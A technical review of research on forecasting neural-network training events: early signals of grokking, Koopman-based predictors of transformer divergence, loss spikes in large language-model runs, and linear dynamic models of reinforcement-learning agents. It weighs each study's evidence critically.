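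Acting on the alarm did not help. Wang and colleagues halved the learning rate when the alarm fired, at a fixed step, or at a random step, with ten runs for each method. None of the three reliably made grokking happen sooner. One run failed to grok when the rate was halved on the alarm, and none failed with the other two methods. One failure is too few to show that the alarm fires at a particularly bad time to halve the rate, but developers so far have no reason to use it to adjust the learning rate.

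### Signals that do not use Koopman models

Several other research groups proposed early signals of grokking in 2026. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how widely a network's internal activations spread. They take the activations just before the output layer for 512 training examples and find the directions in which these vary. If p_k is the share of the variance along direction k, and there are d directions, the spectral entropy is

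H = −Σ p_k log p_k / log d.

H is 1 if the variance is equal in all directions and 0 if a single direction accounts for all of it. In the network studied, d is 128, and H fell from about 0.78 to 0.609 by the time of grokking. These values correspond to variance spread equally over about 44 and 19 directions, respectively.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures how well the activations for different answers separate. For modular arithmetic, all pairs with the same answer form one class. The signal is the average squared distance between class centres, divided by the average squared distance of examples from their own class centre. The method raises a flag when this ratio passes 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

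*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) proposes a signal based on how much the order of two training steps matters. One takes a gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, returns to the starting weights, and takes the steps in the opposite order. If the gradient does not change with the weights, both orders lead to the same end point. The distance between the two end points, divided by the sizes of both steps, therefore indicates how curved the loss is. Flagging grokking requires this value to be above 20 and at least ten times the median of the first three measurements, so it uses no data from later in the run.

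| Signal | Grokking runs flagged in advance | Lead in steps | Test accuracy that counts as grokking | Runs that did not grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman residual, Wang and colleagues | 4 of 5, then 0 of 5 | Median 1,068 | 99% | Alarm in 6 of 12, then in 0 of 11 |
| Spectral entropy, Truong and colleagues | 10 of 10 | Mean 1,020 | 99% | Entropy collapsed in a contrasting network |
| Class separation, Golwala | 8 of 8 | Mean 950 | 95% | None in the main test |
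| Order of gradient steps, Xu | 12 of 12 | Mean 1,117 | 90% | Signal rose 30 to 50 times |

The table covers each study's main experiment on modular arithmetic. The leads are similar in steps, but the runs differ in length. The networks in the entropy study grokked at step 14,360 on average, so their 1,020-step lead was about 7% of the run. Golwala's networks grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900, and their average lead was about a fifth of the run.

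Only Wang and colleagues' row contains a false-positive rate. All ten runs in the main entropy experiment grokked, so none could produce a false alarm. The contrasting network, a multilayer perceptron (a simpler network without attention), was trained on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the level at which the transformers grokked. But its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps, so low entropy does not guarantee generalization.

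The entropy threshold of 0.609 is the average entropy at grokking, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since entropy falls steadily, a run that grokked at 0.654 cannot have crossed 0.609 beforehand. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a separate rule, which fires when entropy drops by more than 0.05 within five measurements, or 1,000 steps. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, that rule fired before grokking in only five of ten runs. The average entropy at grokking on that task was 0.655, so a developer would have to find a new threshold for each task.

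Truong and colleagues also forecast the number of steps left until grokking from the entropy H, as 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65, which gives about 4,700 steps when H is 0.70. They report an average error of 4.1%, measured one step before grokking. At that point, a forecast that grokking will happen immediately would be off by less than 0.01%, or by 1.4% if "one step" means the 200 steps between measurements. Earlier in training, they put the 95% range at about 6,000 steps in either direction. They count their advance warning of 12,370 steps from when the forecast first comes within 20% of the right answer, which can be identified only after the network has grokked. A constant guess of step 14,360 would have been within 20% from the start for any run that grokked between steps 11,967 and 17,950.

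Their strongest evidence comes from mixing 10% of another example's activations into each example's, which kept the entropy from collapsing normally and delayed grokking by 5,020 steps on average. When they also kept the weight norm on its usual path, the delay was 8,304 steps. They conclude that the collapse of entropy, not the norm, is the main driver. Two months later, the same lead author and others reported an apparently conflicting result in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026). They held the norm at chosen levels throughout training, and networks grokked at every level, but a 10% higher norm roughly doubled the time it took. Both results can be true if a larger norm slows the collapse of entropy. As an alarm, the norm has the same limitation as the entropy. In ordinary training, networks grokked at nearly the same norm as long as the task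 and weight decay stayed fixed, but that norm was about 49 at a weight decay of 3 and 63 at 0.3.

Golwala's flag partly reflects the change it is supposed to predict. It uses labelled test examples, so anyone who can compute it can also compute test accuracy. In a separate experiment with five runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the flag was 7% in one run, between 32% and 37% in three, and 99% in the fifth. The flag also depends on grokking being slow. When 40% of the pairs were used for training, the network grokked at step 3,000 and the flag came 500 steps too late. Golwala found that the weight norm lagged behind grokking by 450 steps on average, but that figure depends on the chosen threshold, which was a fall to 75% of the norm's value at step 3,000.

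Golwala also changed the training settings when the flag appeared. Raising the learning rate or the weight decay made grokking happen about 600 steps earlier on average, and cutting the learning rate tenfold prevented it in two of three runs. This shows that the settings affect grokking, but not that the timing of the changes mattered, because no runs received the same changes at other times.

Xu's signal has the clearest problem with false alarms. It passed the tenfold threshold even for the two of the six formulas that never grokked, rising to 30 to 50 times its starting value. In the runs that grokked it reached at least 513 times its starting value, but Xu notes that the two groups overlap early on and separate only in retrospect. The formula alone predicted grokking perfectly, since the same four grokked at all six learning rates and the other two never did. At the lowest learning rate,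 the flag came with 95% of the time to grokking still left, so early that it gave little indication of when grokking would happen.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports that the same signal preceded grokking in all 15 grokking runs on a task about nested brackets, and in 11 of 12 on a task that turns written commands into sequences of actions. The signal is therefore not specific to arithmetic, but these results are better evidence of how often it precedes grokking than of how often it appears without grokking.

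### Forecasts with a limit on false alarms

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, set a stricter standard. A forecaster could raise an alarm in at most 5% of the runs in which the capability never appeared, and Howe fixed the rules and predictions before producing the data for the final tests. The grokking part of the study covers 466 runs of transformers trained on modular arithmetic and simpler networks trained on MNIST digits.

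On MNIST, a combination of several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before generalization, on seeds Howe had set aside. But when Howe changed the training procedure, this forecaster failed, and the lead from the weight norm fell to zero. On modular arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% limit. Some networks that had formed the right internal structure but could not generalize showed more signs of progress than networks about to grok. At first, a spectral signal that needed no labels gave a lead of 34,200 steps. But in the final test it fired in new runs that did not generalize, and it had mainly been detecting Howe's own interventions. Weight decay could confound a test of the Koopman residual in the same way.

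Howe had more success predicting a different change, the appearance of induction heads. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and copy what followed it. They depend on a component that attends to the previous token and forms first. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different seeds, so differences in settings could not explain the predictions. The previous-token component appeared a median of 975 steps before the copying ability, about 15% of the run, and almost perfectly predicted the order in which the networks would acquire that ability. A threshold on the training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead.

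Howe then fixed a forecast interval 300 steps wide and tested it on new configurations. It contained the true time in all ten runs with a wider network and in nine of ten with a different artificial language. Howe also trained ten networks that could not learn to copy because their data contained no repetition, and the alarm fired for none of them. But in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the alarm fired for all ten networks that could not learn to copy. Howe then also required an early improvement in copying, which reduced the false alarms to zero.

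This method works only if researchers already know which component comes first, and for most capabilities they don't. The Koopman residual doesn't require that knowledge, but its false-positive rate in Wang and colleagues' main test was ten times Howe's limit.

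## Predicting whether a transformer's training will diverge

The alarms for grokking all need measurements from a run in progress. In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) try to predict divergence before training starts, using a single pass of data through the untrained network. They define divergence as a loss above 50 or a gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) above 500 at any step. If the prediction were reliable, a developer could reject a bad configuration after about a minute of computing.

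### Layers as time steps

A transformer carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so that

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + f_ℓ(h_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the vector that enters layer ℓ. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Kim and colleagues treat depth as time: the vector is the state, and the layer is the rule that gives the next state.

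In the earlier studies of training, each step of the system was one update of the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and each step goes from one layer to the next, so an eigenvalue describes how a signal changes between those layers. Because each layer has its own weights, it has its own rule, and its eigenvalues apply to that step only. They don't describe training, so linking them to divergence requires a separate argument.

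Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024), in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, had already applied DMD across layers. They point out that a network has no natural time steps, since each layer acts only once. To get a longer record, they inserted ten extra layers into a small trained network and trained only those. Replacing one of the original layers with a DMD model then lowered accuracy on MNIST by 1.4 percentage points in the best case. Using more delays moved the fitted eigenvalues towards the unit circle, and when there were few delays, using more examples left fewer eigenvalues on it. A score that counts eigenvalues near the circle could also be sensitive to the number of delays and examples.

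### From snapshots to a risk score

For each layer, Kim and colleagues typically record 2,048 vectors before the layer as the columns of X and the matching vectors after it as the columns of Y. The columns are separate samples, not successive moments of one trajectory.

Next they whiten the data by subtracting the average vector from each set, then multiplying both sets by the matrix that gives X equal variance in every direction. If the fit keeps every direction, whitening only changes the coordinates, so the eigenvalues stay the same. Whitening matters more in their default recipe, which keeps 32 modes per layer, because DMD normally keeps the directions with the most variance, and after whitening all directions have about the same variance.

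The DMD fit then gives a matrix and its eigenvalues for each layer. Each eigenvalue λ comes with a weighted sum of the vector's entries that should behave like an eigenfunction, meaning that the layer should multiply the sum by λ. Kim and colleagues measure how far the data depart from this, relative to the size of the sum before the layer, and discard λ as unreliable if the mismatch exceeds 0.1.

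The risk score, called the near-unit mass, is the share of eigenvalues with magnitudes between 0.90 and 1.05. A higher share is supposed to mean a higher risk of divergence. The full analysis takes about three seconds per layer on one GPU.

### Why weak damping might be dangerous

The argument for the score is based on how strongly each layer damps disturbances. If every layer multiplies a disturbance by 0.8, less than 0.5% of it remains after 24 layers, compared with 62% if every layer multiplies it by 0.98. Kim and colleagues argue that at high learning rates, each update adds noise to the network, and that in a network that barely damps disturbances, this noise builds up until training fails. Strong damping reduces this risk but makes it harder for information and gradients to pass through the layers.

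They support this with a theorem about matrices whose eigenvectors are at right angles to each other. For a random input of length 1, the average squared length of the output equals the average of |λ|². Each eigenvalue in the near-unit band has |λ|² of at least 0.81, so the average is at least 0.81 times the near-unit mass. This guarantee is weak, because at a near-unit mass of 0.80 it still allows a layer to lose 35% of the signal's squared length.

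The theorem also gives no reason to single out the band around 1. An eigenvalue of 2 damps a disturbance even less than an eigenvalue of 1, so a network with many eigenvalues above 1.05 should be at greater risk, yet the score doesn't count those eigenvalues. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the share above 1.05 does not track divergence. They attribute this to whitening, the limits of a linear fit, and their coarse definition of divergence.

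Other work treats a gain near 1 as a remedy. Earlier theory, which Kim and colleagues cite, holds that deep networks train best when signals neither grow nor shrink as they pass through the layers. *mHC* (2025) applies a similar idea to transformers with several parallel residual streams. Without constraints, the matrices that mix the streams amplified signals by a factor of up to nearly 3,000 across the layers. The method makes each matrix approximately doubly stochastic, with nonnegative entries and rows and columns that each sum to about 1. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) explains that an exactly doubly stochastic matrix can't lengthen a vector, and neither can a product of several. With the constraint, the largest gain fell to about 1.6 and training became more stable. This shows that near-unit propagation isn't dangerous in itself,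 but it doesn't refute the score, because these matrices are only one part of a layer.

### What the main test measured

The main test used 214 runs on an artificial recall task, in which a network is given pairs of keys and values and must return the value for one key. The networks fell into six groups that differed in normalization, the operation that rescales vectors inside a transformer to a standard size. Five groups used different versions of it, and the sixth used none.

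| Normalization | Runs | Diverged | Near-unit mass | Share above 1.05 | Size of largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 2.29 |
| RMSNorm | 12 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| SubLN | 12 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 2.23 |
| DeepNorm | 12 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.94 |
| Post-LN | 69 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 7.48 |
| None | 84 | 81 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 1.11 |

The near-unit mass had an AUROC of 0.995 (interval 0.986 to 1.000). Among the baselines that Kim and colleagues group as gradient-based, the best was the number of loss spikes in the first 500 steps, with an AUROC of 0.758. The gradient norm at the start had an AUROC of 0.621.

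However, all 81 runs that diverged lacked normalization, and only three of the 133 others did. A developer could therefore ignore the eigenvalues and rank runs only by whether the network has normalization. Each diverging run would rank above 130 of the 133 sound runs and tie with the other three. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC is (130 + 1.5)/133, or 0.989. This is inside the interval for the near-unit mass, and checking for normalization requires no forward pass.

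The score can have added at most the difference between 0.989 and 0.995. The small spreads within the groups suggest that every network without normalization scored higher than every network with it. If so, the reported AUROC implies that, within the group without normalization, the score ranked the diverging run above the sound one in about 78% of pairs. But that group contains only three sound runs, and a random score would do as well about one time in twenty.

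The size of the largest eigenvalue should have separated the groups just as well, since it was much smaller in networks without normalization than in any others. Based on the averages in the table, the AUROC would be about 0.98 or higher if small values were taken to predict divergence, and about 0.02 if large values were. Kim and colleagues report 0.845, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

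The test separates runs that diverged from runs that did not, but most of the runs that did not diverge had learned little. Average accuracy in the five normalized groups ranged from 1.4% to 20%. In the configuration that Kim and colleagues describe, each sequence holds four pairs, so a network that picked one of the four values at random would get 25%. The three unnormalized networks that did not diverge averaged 54%.

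Another limitation is that the score doesn't depend on the learning rate, which affects whether a run diverges. Two runs that start from the same weights and data get the same score at the start, even if one uses a learning rate a hundred times as high. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the highest learning rate at which fewer than 20% of runs diverged was 0.005 for Pre-LN networks and 0.002 for networks without normalization.

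### Comparing networks of the same kind

A more useful test compares networks that share a basic design. Kim and colleagues provide one for mixture-of-experts transformers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. They trained 24 networks in each of four configurations without their regularizer:

| Experts | Experts used per token | Near-unit mass | Size of largest eigenvalue | Linear-fit error | Diverged |
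|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.45 | 1.78 | 0.48 | 1 of 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.58 | 2.12 | 0.55 | 2 of 24 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.65 | 2.45 | 0.61 | 4 of 24 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.72 | 2.85 | 0.68 | 6 of 24 |

The near-unit mass ranks the four configurations correctly, but the largest eigenvalue and the error of the linear fit do too, so the table can't show which of the three matters. The ranking is also a poor guide to individual runs. If each run gets the average score of its configuration, the AUROC over all 96 runs is 0.69, far below the headline figure.

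The trend reverses in transformers built with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn the shape of their activation functions. Three of 24 runs diverged at a near-unit mass of 0.52, and four of 24 at 0.48. This result doesn't support the score, but a difference of one run is no real evidence against it.

Near-unit mass predicts divergence less well across different designs. The KAN transformers diverged in 12% to 17% of runs, while none of the 69 Post-LN networks diverged, although their near-unit mass was higher, at 0.66. Models that trained successfully can also have high values, such as the 0.61 to 0.74 found in different parts of LLaMA-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Those values were measured after training, so they aren't strictly false alarms, but they show that no single threshold suits every network.

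The score also performs poorly as a probability. Kim and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.283, so predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by 28 percentage points on average. Treating each group's near-unit mass in the main test as its chance of divergence roughly reproduces this, with an average gap of 31 points. The Post-LN networks account for two-thirds of that gap because their predicted risk was 66% and none of them failed. In the version published in August 2026, the near-unit mass is only a risk score, and anyone who wants probabilities has to fit a separate conversion on held-out runs.

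Fixup and ReZero, two methods meant to make training safer, can give a network the highest possible score. They set the update from each layer to zero at the start of training, so the vector leaves each layer exactly as it entered, every eigenvalue is 1, and the near-unit mass is also 1. Kim and colleagues recognize this failure and advise waiting until a little training has made the updates measurable, but the score is then no longer a prediction made before training. The problem may also affect other networks, because any layer whose update is small compared with the vector will have eigenvalues near 1. The near-unit mass may therefore partly measure how little the layers change the vector.

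### Changing the eigenvalues during training

Kim and colleagues also built a regularizer, an extra term in the loss, that moves the eigenvalues while the network trains. For one layer with eigenvalues λ_j, the term is

Σ_j σ(20(|λ_j| − 1.05)) · s(|λ_j| − 1.05)² + β(m − γ)².

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and s(x) = ln(1 + e^x). The first part penalizes large eigenvalues, adding 0.02 for an eigenvalue of size 0.90, 0.24 for one of size 1.05 and 0.57 for one of size 1.20. In the second part, m is a smooth version of the near-unit mass, γ is a target between 0.3 and 0.5, and β sets how strongly the term pulls m towards the target. The functions must be smooth because a plain count of eigenvalues would give gradient descent no useful gradient. Every 10 to 20 steps, the method fits the eigenvalues for a random half of the layers, averages the term over those layers, multiplies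 the average by a weight α and adds the result to the ordinary loss.

The main experiment used networks without normalization at high learning rates, with 24 runs per method. The regularizer's row for both parts uses α = 0.15.

| Method | Diverged | Near-unit mass | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 24 | 0.85 | – |
| Gradient clipping at 0.5 | 12 of 24 | 0.82 | Under 1% |
| Generic penalty on sensitivity to inputs | 11 of 24 | 0.78 | About 11% |
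| Regularizer, near-unit part only | 10 of 24 | 0.72 | About 11% |
| Regularizer, large-eigenvalue part only | 8 of 24 | 0.68 | About 11% |
| Regularizer, both parts | 3 of 24 | 0.58 | 10.8% |

The fall from 66.7% to 12.5% is too large to be due to chance. Sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer designed to find flat regions of the loss, reduced the figure only to 33.3% and doubled the compute.

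This success does not show that the near-unit mass predicts divergence. An intervention can help even if the quantity it changes doesn't predict which runs will diverge. For example, lowering the learning rate prevents many divergences, but a developer can't use the learning rate to predict which of two runs with the same rate will fail. Kim and colleagues applied the regularizer to every run in a group, so their experiment also doesn't show that the score identifies the runs that need it.

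The ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, raise further doubts about whether the near-unit mass causes divergence. The part aimed at the near-unit mass prevented only one more divergence than the generic penalty. The part aimed at large eigenvalues did slightly better and also reduced the near-unit mass more. Kim and colleagues report a strong correlation between the fall in near-unit mass and the fall in divergence (r = −0.87), but a method that changes several things at once would produce that correlation even if the near-unit mass were a by-product.

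The results for Pre-LN networks are even harder to explain by a reduction in near-unit mass. Their near-unit mass starts at 0.16, below the target of 0.3 to 0.5, so the second part of the regularizer initially pushes it up, which the score counts as a higher risk of divergence. Even so, the highest stable learning rate rose from 0.005 to 0.008.

The benefit is less certain at a more realistic scale. Among transformers with 350 million parameters, 6 of 24 runs diverged without the regularizer and 3 of 24 diverged with it. If the regularizer had no effect, nine divergences would split at least this unevenly between the two groups 46% of the time. Results on real text are stronger when pooled across three smaller sizes, from 25 to 125 million parameters, where divergences fell from 11 of 72 to 3 of 72. The regularizer added 11.8% to the computing at 350 million parameters. Over a run of 450,000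 steps, that would equal the computing needed for about 53,000 more steps.

### How linear are trained transformers?

The score relies on a linear fit to each layer, and two groups appear to disagree about how accurate such fits are. Kim and colleagues report an average error in LLaMA-2 7B of 0.45 in the early layers, 0.58 in the middle and 0.72 in the late ones. Kayal and Dashti (2026) report in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* that a single linear operator shared by all layers predicts the next vector to within about 18% in Qwen2.5-3B.

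Most of the gap comes from dividing the error by different quantities. Kayal and Dashti divide it by the size of the next vector, and Kim and colleagues divide it by the size of the change from one vector to the next. A layer changes its input only modestly, so dividing by the change gives a much larger figure. On five subjects, Kayal and Dashti found an error of 0.190 for the linear operator and 0.245 for the forecast that nothing changes. If the next vector has length 100, the change has length 24.5 and the linear forecast misses by 19. That miss is 78% of the change, which is slightly worse than the figures for LLaMA-2.

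Kayal and Dashti also report that the operator explains about 99% of the variance in the middle layers, but they measure variance from zero rather than from the mean, which makes high values easy to reach. Assuming no change gives an average error of 0.245, which their formula would already count as 94% explained. The fit is much worse at both ends of the network. The operator explains none of the variance in the first step, which takes raw token vectors into the residual stream, and 73% in the last.

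The errors that Kim and colleagues report for LLaMA-2 may not measure nonlinearity. They used at most eight different prompts of up to 64 tokens and repeated them to make 32. Repeated prompts produce the same vectors, so there were at most 512 different ones, each with 4,096 entries. Tu and colleagues proved that a linear map can almost always fit so few vectors exactly, whatever the layer does. The reported errors must therefore come mostly from limiting the fit to a few modes. Kim and colleagues' finding that layers become less linear with depth could mean only that later layers need more modes.

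Kayal and Dashti instead use their operators to compare the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They fit one operator to each subject and compare the 50 strongest modes. For 72% of subjects, the closest match was in the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24% by chance. When they split each subject's questions into two halves, the modes from one half correctly identified the other half among all 57 subjects 97% of the time. They did not try comparing each subject's average vectors, which is simpler and might work as well. They cite Kim and colleagues' work but did not test its predictions, and no other group appears to have published a replication.

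### Loss spikes in large training runs

Large language models nearly always use normalization, and their training still goes wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, counts spikes in the loss during seven stretches of training. Two of the models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on the same data in the same order. Engineers had to roll the smaller one back to an earlier saved copy and resume training 43 times, and the larger one 13 times. A useful predictor would have to anticipate such differences, and it couldn't do so from the presence of normalization, which both models have.

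Whether a run diverges also depends partly on chance. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) added random tokens to clean text and trained each configuration with 20 random seeds. In one example, two of four runs with the same 1.3-billion-parameter design and the same share of noise diverged. More noise and more layers both raised the risk. At 5% noise, a 35-layer network diverged in 15% of runs, while none of the networks trained on clean text with the same settings did.

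A simpler signal is the largest attention logit, the raw score that determines how much one token attends to another. When the learning rate was too high, every run that later diverged had a value above about 4,000 at step 1,000. With noisy data, the threshold was about 1,800. Some stable runs in the same configurations also exceeded the threshold, so it is better for identifying risky settings than for identifying which runs will fail. The earliest divergence also came at around step 1,000, so the signal gave no advance warning for that run.

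Some failures develop so slowly that the untrained network probably contains no sign of them. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained two 404-million-parameter networks whose losses were almost identical for most of training. Then the one with the higher learning rate got steadily worse and never recovered. The cause was in the output layer, where training with Adam made the scores for all possible next tokens drift in the same direction. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But in the 16-bit format common in training, the numbers that can be represented near 1,000 are 4 apart, so scores of 1,000 and 1,001 become equal.

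The rounding error is a promising warning sign because it grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The size of the scores would be a worse one, since the scores also grew in runs that computed the output layer in 32-bit precision and remained stable. Near-unit mass could not have distinguished these stable runs from the ones that failed, because it describes the layers preceding the output layer, before the drift begins.

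Engineers mostly respond to spikes after they happen. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's PaLM team saw about 20 spikes, and each time went back about 100 steps and skipped the data that had triggered it. Meta's OPT team lowered the learning rate and restarted. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rollbacks alone did not stop spikes from recurring in models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The developers traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. They capped those values and, whenever a spike occurred, temporarily used slightly older weights to choose the experts. They do not yet have a full theory of why this works. *InfiX-V1* (2026) attributes most spikes to low numerical precision and extreme activations, and its developers added a similar cap partway through training, after spikes had appeared.

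The largest *K2-Horizon* model, with 375 billion parameters, had an automatic monitor that read the training loss every 30 minutes. It restarted the run from a saved copy if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once. The run needed 40 rollbacks, including manual ones. The developers also tested whether the gradient norm gives advance warning of loss spikes. In the first phase of training, a rise of one standard deviation over the last ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9, but rises 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. The developers think the later rise may be part of the spike because the two are so close together. *Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe et al., 2026) finds that instabilities coincide with surges in the rescaled curvature described earlier, which also grows with depth, but these surges may not precede the instabilities.

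One episode suggests that earlier warning is possible in principle. Near step 199,555, the loss of the 375-billion-parameter model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run was resumed repeatedly from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. A replay from step 196,000 passed the same point without a spike. The checkpoint at step 199,500 therefore already made a spike likely while the loss still looked normal. Researchers could use pairs of checkpoints like these to test whether Koopman eigenvalues, or any simpler measurement, can distinguish a checkpoint that is likely to spike from one that isn't.

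## Reinforcement-learning agents in simulated control tasks

After training, an agent's weights stay fixed, but its behaviour can still become unstable, because each action changes what the agent observes next. Take an environment with one variable x and an action u,

x′ = 1.1x + 0.5u,

and let the policy be u = −kx, a push against x that gets stronger as k increases. Substituting gives x′ = (1.1 − 0.5k)x, so the closed loop has the eigenvalue 1.1 − 0.5k. At k = 0.4 it is 0.9, and disturbances die out. At k = 0.1 it is 1.05, and a disturbance doubles about every 14 steps. The same environment is therefore stable under one policy and unstable under the other.

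Rozwood, Mehrez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Koopman-Assisted Reinforcement Learning* that an environment under a fixed policy runs by itself. Plain DMD on x alone can therefore recover the loop's eigenvalue. Records of how the environment responds to fixed actions are less helpful. *Koopman–Nemytskii Operator of Nonlinear Controlled Systems and Its Learning for Controller Synthesis* (2025) gives the example dx/dt = x − 2x² sgn(x) + a, where a is the action. No constant action can hold this system at x = 0, because that is a resting point only when a = 0, and then it is unstable. The policy a = −kx holds it there for any k above 1.

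### Fitting a linear model to an agent's trials

Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, uses DMD with control to study how agents change during training. The model is z′ = Az + Bu, where z stacks several recent states and u is the action. Redman takes two numbers from each fit. One is the size of A's largest eigenvalue, as a measure of stability. The other is the rank of the controllability matrix

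[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(n−1)B],

where n is the number of entries in z. The columns of B show where the actions push z after one step, the columns of AB show where those pushes have carried it one step later, and so on. The rank counts the independent directions in which the actions can move z. Redman scales it so that 1 means the actions can steer z anywhere.

For example, suppose a cart has position p and velocity v, and a push u acts on it so that p′ = p + v and v′ = v + u. Then B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1). These vectors are linearly independent, so the rank is 2 out of 2. The push changes the velocity at once and the position a step later. If z also included the position and velocity of a second cart that the push doesn't affect, the rank would be 2 out of 4, or 0.5 after scaling.

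Redman studied three standard tasks:

| | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Balance a pole on a moving cart | Swing the end of a two-link arm above a line | Land gently in a marked area |
| Numbers in the state | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Possible actions | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Training epochs | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Epochs between fits | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Maximum steps per trial | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |

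For each task, Redman trained 25 agents with PPO, which limits how far an update can change the policy, and 25 with A2C, which has no such limit. At every checkpoint, each agent ran 100 new trials, and Redman fitted one model to all of them.

In CartPole, the PPO agents did better than the A2C agents after epoch 200, and their largest eigenvalue was closer to 1. In LunarLander, the PPO agents again scored higher, but their largest eigenvalue was smaller and their rank was higher. Redman interprets both results as signs of more stable motion. In Acrobot, the A2C agents improved quickly at first while their largest eigenvalue fell. The PPO agents later overtook them, with a larger fall in the eigenvalue and a larger rise in the rank. Here Redman interprets the fall as a sign of less stable motion, which suits a task where the agent has to swing the arm upwards instead of holding it still.

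The largest eigenvalue was therefore smaller when play was better in all three tasks. A smaller eigenvalue should mean more stable motion, but better play coincided with more stable motion in two tasks and less stable motion in the third. The two interpretations are compatible if a fall towards 1 from above indicates steadier motion and a fall further below 1 indicates short-lived motion. A developer would then need to know what good play looks like before deciding whether a change in the eigenvalue is a warning.

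### What the fitted matrices describe

The environment's rule doesn't change during training, so if A described only the environment, it would hardly change in a task where the rule is nearly linear. CartPole is such a task, because a trial ends once the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees. With the simulator's standard settings, the tilt of an almost upright pole grows by a factor of about 1.08 per step if nothing pushes the cart. A fit that recovered the environment's rule would find this eigenvalue whether the agent was good or bad. Redman's estimates changed during training, so they must also reflect the policy or the details of the fit.

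The policy can affect A because, as described earlier, many pairs of A and B fit equally well if the actions are an exact linear function of the state. The algorithm still returns one pair, because the pseudoinverse picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. For the environment at the start of this section, it gives:

| | Eigenvalue of the loop | Fitted A | Fitted B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with k = 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.04 | −0.10 |
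| Policy with k = 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.78 | −0.31 |
| True values | – | 1.10 | 0.50 |

With the stronger policy, the environment appears stable, although its true A is 1.1 in both cases. The fitted B also has the wrong sign.

Besides random actions, extra knowledge can help separate A and B. In an example from Proctor and colleagues, feedback makes a variable with an eigenvalue of 1.5 appear to have one of 0.5, and their method recovers 1.5 once they supply the true B. In *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation*, Dahdah and Forbes (2023) use a known linear controller and a signal from outside the loop to fit the loop and the environment together. They warn that treating a controller's outputs as independent inputs biases the estimates.

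Redman's agents choose between a few discrete actions, usually with some randomness, so their actions are not a linear function of the state and the problem does not arise in its exact form. However, agents tend to choose less randomly as they learn, which leaves less independent variation for separating A and B.

For CartPole, Redman kept enough directions to account for 95% of the data, so the number of directions can differ between agents. Measurements with large values count most towards the 95%. The cart's position can reach 2.4, while the tilt stays below 0.21 radians, so the fit may give little weight to the tilt, which the agent is trying to control. Redman checked that every fit had a mean squared error below 0.01, but if the tilt was typically 0.05 radians, a model that always predicted zero tilt would have an error of only 0.0025 for the tilt.

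The action encoding can also inflate the rank. Each action has its own entry in u, which is 1 when the agent chooses that action and 0 otherwise, so the entries always add up to 1. B can therefore include a constant influence, such as gravity in LunarLander, which the controllability matrix then counts as something the agent can control.

All three tasks are also simpler than most real uses of agents. Redman restricted the study to deterministic environments with fixed rules, where the agent can observe the full state.

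### A flat reward followed by a rise

The result closest to a forecast comes from the A2C agents in CartPole. Their median reward stayed nearly flat for 1,000 epochs. The largest eigenvalue first moved in the wrong direction, but late in this period it began to fall, and the rank rose. Redman suspected that the agents were improving in a way the reward did not yet reflect, and trained them for another 1,000 epochs to test this. The reward began to rise after epoch 1,000 and was much higher by epoch 1,600.

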